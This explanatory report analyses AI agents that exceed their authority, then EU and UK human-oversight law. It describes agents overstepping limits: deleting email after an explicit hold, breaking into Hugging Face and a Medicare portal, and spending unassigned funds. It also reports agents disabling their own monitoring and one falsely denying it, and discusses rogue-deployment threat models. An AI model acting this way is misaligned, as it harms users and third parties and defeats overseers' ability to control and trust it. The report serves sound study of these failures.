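Summer Yue, whose job as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs is to make AI systems do what people intend, gave an equally clear instruction. For weeks she had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox without trouble. In February 2026 she pointed it at her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The agent started deleting email. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on until she ran to her computer.

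The agent probably failed because the real inbox was much bigger than the test one. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time. When a session exceeds that limit, many harnesses replace the older text with a summary, and if the summary leaves out a rule, the model continues without it. Something like this seems to have happened to Yue's rule.

A lost rule and an ignored rule look the same to the user, but they have different causes. An agent that has lost a rule is in the same position as the agents in AM-Bench that never received one, and those obeyed the missing rule in fewer than 5% of runs. In that case, the people who designed the harness made a latent error, which they could correct by storing rules where no summary can remove them. That would not stop an agent from breaking a rule it can still read, which is a fault in the model.

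An agent's own account is poor evidence of which of these happened. When Yue asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied that it did and had "violated it". But her question reminded it of the rule, so it could have given that answer either way. Replit's agent also confessed afterward. The text each model received just before the deletion would be better evidence.

A lost rule also can't explain why Yue's orders to stop had no effect, because those orders were new. Perhaps the harness didn't pass them on while the agent was busy, or the model disregarded them. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", and she had given delete access to an agent that only needed to read. As with Amazon's Kiro, the broad access explains why nothing stopped the agent, but not why it started deleting.

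### What the 19.2% figure measures

Two cases can't show how common such behaviour is. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents that exceeded their instructions and developed them into 286 test tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work. Four models each attempted every task in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, making 6,864 runs.

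In one task, a user asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and lets it consult an online forum. An agent that posts the user's code there, under the user's name, has overstepped even if it finds the bug.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. In about 90% of those runs they also finished the task, so a user who checked only the result could easily have missed the overstep. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. That holds for tasks like these, which recreate the kinds of situations in which real agents had already gone wrong, but it is not an estimate for everyday work.

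The 19.2% combines wrong guesses about deliberately vague instructions with breaches of limits that most people would take for granted. It does not measure disobedience, because the researchers made sure that nothing in a task named the forbidden act or warned against it.

In the forum task, adding "don't post anything" would probably have worked, because agents in AM-Bench nearly always obeyed rules the user spelled out. But few users would think to add it, and nobody can list everything an assistant shouldn't do. In another task, the user told Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its own workspace, but in one run it searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

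Several other results bear on the cause:

| Comparison | Overstep rate |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Overstep would or wouldn't cause direct harm (matched tasks) | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Hidden malicious instructions or ordinary pressures (matched tasks) | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent did or didn't consult the user before finishing | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The ordinary pressures included an approved procedure that was slower than a forbidden shortcut. Agents gave in to these pressures more often than to an attacker's instructions, perhaps because developers have trained them to resist attacks. The difference between harmful and harmless oversteps could be due to chance.

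The last comparison supports the advice to let agents ask questions, though it doesn't prove that asking caused the difference. A program played the user and refused every forbidden action an agent proposed, which real users would do less reliably. In the 14% of runs where an agent consulted the user and still overstepped, it had either asked about something else or gone ahead despite the refusal.

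### A rival's work within reach

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested agents whose permissions went beyond their explicit assignments. Two copies of the same model each prepared a software release. Each agent had a written record of which release it was responsible for, but the system allowed either one to cancel or restart the other's work.

In the competitive version of the test, an agent's reward depended on how far ahead of its rival it finished:

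reward = 50 + (own score − rival's score) ÷ 2

An agent heading for a score of 0 while its rival heads for 100 would receive nothing. If it ruins the rival's release, both score 0 and its reward rises to 50. Kanchi compared this with an independent reward, and also varied whether the agent's list of possible actions included interfering with the rival and whether the list stated the benefit. These are the runs with interference, out of 52:

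| Reward | Interference on the list | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes, with its benefit | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Yes | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes, with its benefit | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The assignment and permissions were the same in every row, so neither can explain the differences. Agents always had the tool to interfere, but they never did when the list left that option out. An explicit ban on touching the rival's release might have helped, but Kanchi didn't test one. Whoever writes the reward and the list clearly has a lot of influence, and in a real company that would be a person or a program that a person configured.

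Kanchi also tried enforcing the assignment in a second setting, where two agents handled security incidents against deadlines. Without enforcement, Sonnet 4.5's interference made its rival miss a deadline in 15 of 40 runs. A program that refused any action on the rival's incident reduced that to zero. Agents still sometimes exaggerated the urgency of their own incident to get ahead, which the program couldn't prevent because it only checked whose incident an action affected.

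### The same test with different models

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of 100 runs across both settings. In the version of the security test that stated the benefit, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine of 10 runs. The newer models had only 10 runs each in that version, too few to rule out a true interference rate as high as about 26%. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised that it was in a test. The newer models' written reasons mostly concerned harm and fairness. Only about 28% of those reasons mentioned whose work it was, so the models might overstep when the action seems harmless.

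Zhang and colleagues found smaller differences between their four models, which overstepped in 15.4% to 23.7% of runs with all harnesses and effort levels combined. The lowest rate for any single set-up was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at the same effort in the same harness. Every model received the same instructions, so users' wording can't explain that gap. The harness also made a difference, as GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

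### Incidents that OpenAI disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then set up a public page for reports of misbehaving agents. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI had typically taken months to discover or disclose them.

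Forlini describes the two June cases below. The October cases come from ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

| Case | What the agent did | How it justified this |
|---|---|---|
| Research task, June | Got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data | Repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical, then went ahead |
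| Cryptocurrency test, June | Made a payment from a wallet that the testers hadn't given it | Questioned whether it had permission, then called the funds "effectively abandoned" |
| Repair of a testing system, October | Switched off automatic alerts to the security team | Applied an earlier instruction not to send messages |
| Transfer of a program, October | Removed the program's monitoring, then told the programmer it hadn't | Wanted to match a reference version |

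In both June cases, the agent raised the question of permission in its written reasoning before it acted. Such reasoning doesn't always show accurately how a model reached its decision, but it is better evidence than a later apology. The agents could have asked a person but decided for themselves, and a clearer instruction would mostly have told them something they had already considered.

Clearer wording might have made more difference in October. The instruction not to send messages was about a search through the workplace chat history, and "don't post in the chat" would have been harder to apply to security alerts. The other programmer could have asked for a copy of the reference version but with the monitoring kept. But neither had much reason to expect a routine request to affect the monitoring, and no gap in the instructions explains the false denial.

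OpenAI hasn't determined whether these agents followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring, and says it has no "satisfying explanation". Better instructions would help if the agents were overzealous, but agents inclined to avoid monitoring could find another excuse to do so. The Korea Times adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

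### The Medicare portal

Another of OpenAI's agents broke into a website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and ran it without the safeguards it usually applies to its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from a different agency, the agent entered Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

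OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email the Australian government. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects "minor".

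An instruction to use only published data might have kept the agent out. But people who ask for research on medical spending don't normally tell the researcher not to break into anything. The agent had also just failed to get non-public data elsewhere, which should have suggested that such data was off limits.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* makes a similar argument about the July break-in. It assumes OpenAI's prompt didn't forbid hacking other companies, so in one sense the AI only did what it was told. But people who worry about misaligned AI have always expected it to pursue a stated goal in ways nobody wanted, and nobody can forbid all of those in advance. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that breaking into another firm was clearly not an acceptable way for the agent to get its answer.

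### People's share in these incidents

In their own reports, the companies hold people more responsible. In July, Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins during its tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on very hard or impossible tasks that drove the agents to "cheat", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

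Accurate information would have helped most in Anthropic's case. Its testers had mistakenly told the models that real systems were out of reach. The models compromised three outside organisations in what Anthropic calls the "false belief" that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic's staff made an error much like the one behind the Cali crash, where the letter R meant different things on the chart and in the computer.

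Training may have contributed at OpenAI. In the hospital data case, an automated grader didn't consistently flag the agent's break-in. Forlini cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a scoring program doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the model for it and makes the model more likely to cheat again. People build the graders, so such a failure would be a latent error. Supervision was also weak. After OpenAI described adding monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions, Stephen Casper, a Harvard policy researcher, told Scientific American that this should be standard.

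OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. These changes make sense whether the agents or the staff were to blame, and none of them involves writing clearer instructions.

### Past accidents and more capable agents

Accident records come from agents with limited abilities, so they may say little about the risk from better ones. The harm that an agent starts depends on three things:

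expected harm = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that it succeeds × damage if it succeeds

A more capable agent could succeed more often and do more damage even if it made no more attempts. Suppose that users' mistakes cause 90 losses in a year, and that agents make 1,000 harmful attempts of their own, of which 10 succeed. People then start 90% of the losses. If half of the agents' attempts succeed the next year and nothing else changes, people's share falls to

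90 ÷ (90 + 500) = 15%

The 90% was correct for the first year but would have been a terrible forecast for the second.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that the AI evaluation group METR began for a report covering February and March 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. Of these, 25 had elements of both overreach and deception. Some came close in severity to the steps an agent would need to take to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", in which it runs outside human control. METR thinks that making such a deployment withstand a determined effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities these agents have shown, but this would become less reassuring as agents improve. None of these agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But in October, OpenAI reported one agent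 that had switched off security alerts and another that had removed its monitor. METR relies mostly on what companies publish, and it can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

The argument shows that a share calculated from past accidents can't settle the question for agents with very different abilities. It doesn't show that agents will become more dangerous than people, because the chance of a harmful attempt could fall faster than the other two terms rise. The newer Claude models in Kanchi's test interfered less than Sonnet 4.5. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that finished more tasks were neither more nor less likely to overstep.

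A defender of the human-error view can reply that people will still choose what a more capable agent may access, how to test it and whether to release it. People made those choices in every incident described here, which is a good reason to hold companies responsible. A review for the Australian government suggested a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The minister for cybersecurity, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was dangerous.

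But this reply is about the people who build and deploy agents, not users, and it assumes those people know enough to choose well. OpenAI took almost two months to document what its agent had done in the Medicare portal, and in October it couldn't explain why two other agents had weakened their monitoring.

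## Laws that require a person to oversee the machine

The European Union's AI Act requires a person to oversee every AI system it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act takes nearly the opposite approach by letting the person in the driving seat stop watching the road and making a company responsible for how the car drives. The main provisions of both laws have yet to take effect.

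### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it. The article lists five things the overseer must be able to do. People lacked most of them in the accidents and experiments described earlier, although many of those machines would fall outside the Act:

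| The overseer must be able to | Example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves oddly | Ford's manual did not mention that its cruise control could ignore stationary cars at high speed |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Radiologists followed wrong suggestions |
| Interpret the output correctly | The Patriot crew took a mislabelled Tornado for a missile |
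| Disregard, override or reverse the output | MCAS kept pushing the nose down after pilots corrected it |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Summer Yue's agent kept deleting email after she told it to stop |

The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not help much, since a general warning did not protect clinicians from the bias in the chest X-ray experiment.

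Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Article 14 puts the duty on the provider. Article 26, which covers deployers, doesn't mention automation bias, even though the deployer decides how many screens one person watches and for how long.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An overseer who had to ask a manager before stopping the system would probably lack the necessary authority. "Support" is vaguer, but it could cover failings such as Uber leaving its test operators alone. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

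In one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

Neither article specifies how often an overseer must catch an error for the oversight to count as effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that such questions are hard to answer with traditional compliance tests. An inspector can check that a stop button works and that staff attended a course. To find out whether staff would notice a rare fault, the inspector would have to plant faults and count how many they caught, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

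### Later dates and a weaker duty of AI literacy

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates, set out in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), depend on the type of system:

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
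| High-risk because of its use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is, or protects, a regulated product such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the date above | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems is broad. A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

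Cars and aircraft fall almost entirely outside these rules, because the AI Act leaves them to their own safety laws. The EU plans to add requirements to those laws that correspond to Article 14, but not to Article 26. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. A factory robot's maker will therefore have to design it for human oversight by August 2028, but the AI Act won't regulate whom the factory puts in charge of the robot.

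The duty of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly, has applied since February 2025 and covers far more than high-risk systems. Originally, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. Since July 2026 they have only had to "support the development" of AI literacy, and the law does not require them to guarantee any particular level for anyone. The European Commission had proposed removing the duty on companies, but the European Parliament rejected that, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

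This change doesn't weaken the training that Article 26 will require for overseers. The article's wording is the same in the amended Act, as reproduced in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. But until December 2027 at the earliest, the AI Act's only general training duty is the weaker one.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it or the road "with a view to immediate intervention". Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise need a driver to keep watch, so they would not qualify, and the person using them would legally remain the driver.

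Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the test. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the government can order the company to fix the problem, compensate people or pay a penalty. It can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. For cars with nobody ready to take the controls, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey.

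A person who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act, this person commits no offence because of how the car drives. This immunity doesn't cover the user's condition, so a user could still be prosecuted for being drunk. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car badly parked, or tampering with it so that it drives itself where it shouldn't.

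The most important limit on the user's immunity is the transition demand, the car's request that the user take control within a set time. The car must keep driving safely during that time, signal when it ends, and deal safely with a user who hasn't responded. The user generally loses the immunity once the time is up.

The Act requires only that this time be long enough. At 70 mph, a car would travel half a mile in the time the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took to resume control. The government's draft safety principles, published for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026), leave the handover to other rules. They set the general standard at that of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than that of the average driver with whom Waymo compares its cars.

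Ministers justify the change partly by pointing to human error. *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), a government press release, says the technology "could cut out human error altogether" and that drivers contribute to 88% of reported collisions. Like the American 94%, this figure measures only drivers' involvement. The consultation, however, says it is unrealistic to expect no collisions at all.

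Britain has brought only some of the Act into force. Rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Restrictions on how companies market automated vehicles will take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The official text, updated to 11 June 2026, marks the authorisation scheme and the user's immunity as not yet in force.

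The government can't authorise any car under the Act until Parliament has approved the safety principles, so nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge yet. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects ministers to present the principles in 2027. In October 2026, companies were testing driverless cars in London, but no fully autonomous passenger service had opened anywhere in Europe, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

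### One missed warning under both laws

Suppose both laws are fully in force. They cover different machines, so one supervisor is in a self-driving car in Britain and another is at a hospital in the EU, overseeing an AI system that adjusts patients' medication. Each has spent four hours with a machine that has worked perfectly. The machine then displays a warning, the supervisor doesn't notice, and someone is hurt.

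In Britain, criminal responsibility depends mainly on when the collision happens and what the car did:

| Collision | User-in-charge | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Before the time to take over has run out | Immune | Answers for any traffic offence the car appears to commit |
| Afterwards, although the car dealt with the missed demand as required | Can be prosecuted as a driver | Has met its duties on the handover |
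| Afterwards, because the car didn't deal safely with the missed demand | Immune again | Has breached the terms of its authorisation |

The user can spend four hours reading without committing a driving offence but must still respond to the demand to take over. If they take over in time and then crash because of something the car had already done, the immunity still applies, provided they drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in that situation.

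A user who relies on the immunity must prove that the car was driving itself and that the time to take over had not run out. The best evidence will usually be in the car's records, so the user will depend on the company to supply it. If the car mishandled a missed demand to take over, the user needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

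Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a person harmed by a self-driving car can generally claim compensation from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

At the EU hospital, an investigator would first ask whether the provider had made the warning easy enough to notice and understand, and then whether the hospital had chosen a competent person and given them training, authority and support. A hospital that made one person watch 30 patients' screens through a night shift would have difficulty showing that it had supported that person. Authorities could fine the provider or the hospital for breaking these rules.

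If the provider and deployer had both met their obligations, Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act wouldn't determine who was responsible for the missed warning. The articles impose no personal duty on the supervisor, but they don't protect the supervisor from liability. Whether the supervisor was at fault would depend on national negligence, employment and criminal law, and the patient would have to seek compensation under national law or the EU's rules on defective products.

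Britain can give a clearer answer only because the Act excludes cars that need a supervisor. The hospital system might be useful long before it is safe to leave unsupervised. Neither law fully solves the out-of-the-loop problem. Under the British law, nobody has to watch for hours, but someone is still expected to take over at short notice. Under the EU law, a person is expected to do both.

### Elish on blame and Green on false reassurance

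The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to such a supervisor. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the supervisor to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the system's reputation and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

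The Tempe case fits this description well, since prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The British Act can be read as a partial remedy, because its immunity covers the period when the user has no real control. But a user who misses a transition demand loses that immunity and can again be blamed as the nearest person.

Elish's argument rests on a few cases, so it doesn't show how often blame falls this way. Courts sometimes spread blame more widely, as in the Autopilot verdict and the Air France appeal. Some operators also deserve much of the blame, including the BlueCruise driver who had been drinking.

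Ben Green of the University of Michigan is more concerned about what oversight rules allow organisations to do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He points to research suggesting that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overriding only those. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Agencies can then adopt a system they would otherwise have had to reject, and its vendor can blame the overseer when it goes wrong.

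A commentator quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

Green would still allow human involvement, but he proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

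The experiments on automation bias support Green's first step, though less so for tasks that people do better than the machine. His second step is harder to prove, because it requires knowing what an agency would have done without the oversight rule. For example, hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model despite its flaws, but that doesn't show they did so because of an oversight rule.

The AI Act partly addresses Green's criticism. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to reduce risks that may remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't lawfully use an overseer to make up for a system that doesn't meet them. But the article doesn't explicitly require evidence that overseers catch mistakes. Regulators could read that requirement into the word "effectively", and the delayed technical standards would be a good place to specify a test of whether overseers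 do so.

### The case for a person who can intervene

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that no test covers every situation, so somebody must be able to stop a machine when it does something its designers didn't foresee. A named overseer also gives people harmed by a decision someone to complain to. Without one, the provider, deployer and data supplier can each blame the others.

This is a good argument for giving people the power to intervene, but a weaker one for relying on them to notice every failure. A hospital can give a nurse a stop button and the authority to use it, while basing its safety case on automatic limits to each dose. The nurse then adds protection without being the patient's only safeguard against a software error. The hospital could also plant errors to test whether the nurse catches them, as Green's proposal implies.

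A law can also give responsibility to someone other than the person nearest the machine. The British Act allows the government to require each authorised company to nominate an individual responsible for the information the company gives regulators. That person can't stop a car in an emergency, but has more influence than a passenger over whether regulators learn of a fleet-wide fault.

Recent political calls for human control don't define the kind of control required. In November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These are subjects for negotiation, and they don't specify who must be able to stop a system, how quickly, or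 what evidence would show that they could.

Burnham's government is also preparing to authorise cars that nobody watches. The two policies conflict if control means that a person must supervise each machine while it works, but not if it means that people set the safety standard, check the results and can withdraw permission. A compact that left "control" undefined would let a company claim to have kept humans in control by assigning someone to watch a screen for eight hours.
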